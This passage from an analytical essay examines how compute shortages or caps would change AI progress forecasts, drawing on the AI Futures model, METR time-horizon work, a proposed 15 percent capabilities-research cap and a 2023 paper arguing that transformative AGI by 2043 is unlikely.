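Simpler models handle the loss of chips a company already has badly. Many of them, including Davidson's, multiply the quality of today's algorithms by all the compute ever spent on training. Dividing that total by ten to represent a tenfold cut makes AI suddenly less capable, although the company still has the AI systems it has trained. If the total stays the same, each new algorithm also improves training runs that finished years ago, and the cut hardly matters. A modified version of the AI Futures model avoids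 both errors by applying new algorithms only to compute spent after their discovery. In this version, a company with a tenth of the compute takes about six times as long to get from one level of AI to another, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown is greater than the 2.5-fold loss of research effort because the cut also shrinks training runs and leaves fewer chips to run AI researchers.

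### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what would happen to it if compute grew more slowly. They assumed that algorithms improve at the rate

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

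Here *A* is the quality of algorithms, as in the model by Whitfill and Wu, and 1 − *β* replaces their *φ*. But experiment compute, *E*, is the only research effort, so there is no term for human or artificial researchers. After a transition that Whitfill and colleagues expect to take months, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*, so halving the growth rate of *E* also halves the rate at which *A* settles.

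Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of AI systems, meaning the length of tasks they can complete, doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research and training compute grew at nearly the same rate. Because both grew steadily, the model implies that the time horizon is a power of effective compute, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

To check this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family's developers had used nearly the same methods for all its models. On logarithmic scales, task length rose with training compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. With ten times the training compute, task length was about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

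For the forecast itself, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. These are the resulting delays, compared with a continuation of the old trend:

| Task length and reliability | Delay |
|---|---|
| One week, 50 percent | 2 years |
| One month, 50 percent | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month, 80 percent | 7 years |
| One week, 50 percent, if extra compute helps less and less | 7 years |

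Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls after the slowdown. The last row assumes that the flattening for large models is real, and it shows how much the forecast depends on a slight bend in a line through 30 data points.

The forecast's weakest assumption is that only experiments limit algorithmic progress. This rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the forecast cannot be evidence against one. Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version that includes human researchers and gives labour two thirds of the weight. In this version, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6-fold per year. Labour could grow much faster if AI systems supplied it, and the slowdown could then be much milder.

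The baseline growth rate of 3.3-fold per year already looks too slow. According to the METR measurements that Tadepalli used in 2026, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown 6.9-fold per year. At that pace from November 2025, when the paper appeared, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by late 2027 or early 2028. That would be before most of the projected slowdown, so the four-year delay would nearly disappear.

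The faster pace is also evidence against strict proportionality between compute growth and horizon growth. OpenAI's compute for research and training grew about 2.7-fold in 2025, no faster than in the period the model was fitted to, but the horizon's annual growth factor doubled. Something besides compute, perhaps reasoning models or AI assistance, seems to have sped up progress, though one company's rough figures are not enough to reject the model.

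### Two dates from one slowdown

Assumptions about algorithmic progress can affect a forecast more than the slowdown itself. Suppose AGI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the largest training run at the start of 2027. This figure is illustrative, since nobody knows the real one. At Epoch AI's measured rates (3.6 times per year for physical compute and 3.0 for algorithms), effective compute grows 10.8 times per year, so the 10,000-fold increase takes 3.9 years.

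Now suppose the growth rate of compute halves, so that it grows 1.9 times per year. If insight drives algorithmic progress, algorithms keep improving threefold per year. If experiments drive it, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, their growth rate halves too, to 1.7 times. The table gives the date of AGI in each case, and shows how it changes if the requirement is larger or smaller:

| Effective compute still needed | No slowdown | Only compute slows | Both slow |
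|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | December 2028 | August 2029 | November 2030 |
| 10,000 times | November 2030 | April 2032 | September 2034 |
| 1,000,000 times | October 2032 | December 2034 | August 2038 |

In the middle row, the same shortage of chips delays AGI by 17 months on one assumption and almost four years on the other, a difference of about two and a half years. That difference grows in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude remaining, so the dispute matters less if AGI is close.

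The actual date probably falls between those in the two columns. If experiment compute has a weight of 0.45, as in Greenblatt's formula, and labour continues to grow as fast as compute did before the slowdown, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency falls by 22 percent. AGI then arrives in early 2033 in the 10,000-fold case. If labour and experiment compute are strong complements, the date is closer to the one in the right-hand column.

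### A 15 percent cap on capabilities research

Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project have proposed limiting compute deliberately. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they estimate that capping research on AI capabilities at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The cap would cover running experiments, producing training data, training more capable models, and running AI systems that help with any of this. Companies could use the remaining chips to serve customers or do safety research.

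Larsen and Dean describe their estimate of a one-year slowdown as rough. They reason that a slowdown has to reduce at least one input to research or make companies use it less efficiently. In their example of a company without a cap, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research, and another 2 percent serves customers whose conversations the company uses for training. A 15 percent cap would cut this combined share by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute grows fourfold per year, capabilities research regains its old amount of compute after about 13 months. With threefold growth, this takes about 16 months. The cap therefore sets the company's research compute back by a little over a year.

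The AI Futures model gives a comparable result with a different method. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. With a 4.4-fold cut, the explosion would therefore take 2.8 times as long. The delay depends on how fast progress would otherwise have been. An explosion that would have taken seven months would take about 20, a delay of roughly a year, while one that would have taken two years would be delayed by more than three and a half years.

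The cap cuts research compute once but does not change its growth rate, because 15 percent of a growing total also grows. The delay is therefore about a year, whereas permanently halving growth would delay each successive milestone by more. The example company may be unusual. A company that devotes half its compute to research, as OpenAI did in 2025, would face a 3.3-fold cut and recover in ten to 13 months. If it used the freed chips to earn money from customers, it could buy more chips and recover sooner.

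A halt to software research while chip production continues would have the opposite problem. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought points out that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the hardware overhang would make the intelligence explosion 25 times as fast, and a year's progress would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and the same progress would take less than a day.

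The calculation for 2033 is plausible, but the one for 2040 extends the fivefold rule too far. With current delays between chips, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes at least 4.6 hours, no matter how many chips the developer has. Only five such runs fit in a day, one after another, and that leaves no time for testing. A large stock of hardware could still make the change dangerously fast, but it could not speed up every step equally.

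### A pessimistic forecast from 2023

The strongest claim that hardware would hold AGI back came from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a semiconductor physicist by training who worked at OpenAI. They entered the paper in a contest that Open Philanthropy had set up to test its own views. They defined transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and required it to be in large-scale use by 2043. This is a much higher bar than building an AGI that is expensive to run.

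They listed ten conditions, estimated the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiplied. The result was 0.4 percent. Two of the conditions concern computing hardware:

- Running an AGI has to cost less than $25 per hour for work equivalent to one person's. They gave this 16 percent, the lowest figure of the ten.
- The world has to produce enough chips and electricity to run AGI at scale. They gave this 46 percent.

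The two hardware conditions have a combined probability of 7.4 percent. If both were certain, the overall probability would rise from 0.4 to 5.4 percent, so hardware accounts for nearly half of the pessimism on a logarithmic scale. The remaining conditions include finding the right algorithms (60 percent), teaching AI faster than people learn (40 percent), building cheap robots (60 percent) and avoiding wars and regulation that would stop progress.

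For the $25 condition, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. At the spring 2026 price of $4.08 an hour for a Blackwell chip, $25 rents six chips for an hour. Together the chips perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is 13 times what Carlsmith thought would probably be enough but less than 1/7,000 of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate. They gave the condition a 16 percent chance rather than zero because they allowed for an error of four orders of magnitude in either direction.

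Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's hardware forecast looks reasonable so far. They expected chips to become at most about 100 times as cost-efficient in 15 years, and Epoch AI's estimate of the historical improvement, about 30 percent per year, compounds to 51-fold over the same period. The bigger question is how far better methods can reduce the computation an AGI needs. In training, three years of algorithmic progress at the recent rate are equivalent to more than a decade of improvement in chips. The computation needed to run a model may not fall as quickly, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders probably gave algorithmic progress too little weight.

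Scarcity could also keep the price above $25 after researchers solve the technical problem. If an AI system can do an engineer's work on one chip, companies will bid up the rent of that chip towards an engineer's wage until manufacturers can supply enough chips. An engineer's pay of $250,000, spread over every hour of the year, comes to about $28.50 an hour. The first AGI might therefore cost little in electricity and still fail the $25 test for years.

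The production condition already looks easier to meet if AGI needs relatively few chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. A wafer yields around 60 chips of the H100's size, so the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 correspond to roughly 330,000 wafers. A billion wafers is still about 3,000 times more, and manufacturers are unlikely to reach that number by 2043 because each new factory takes two to three years to build. The number of wafers needed, like the $25 condition, depends on how much computation AGI requires, which is unknown.
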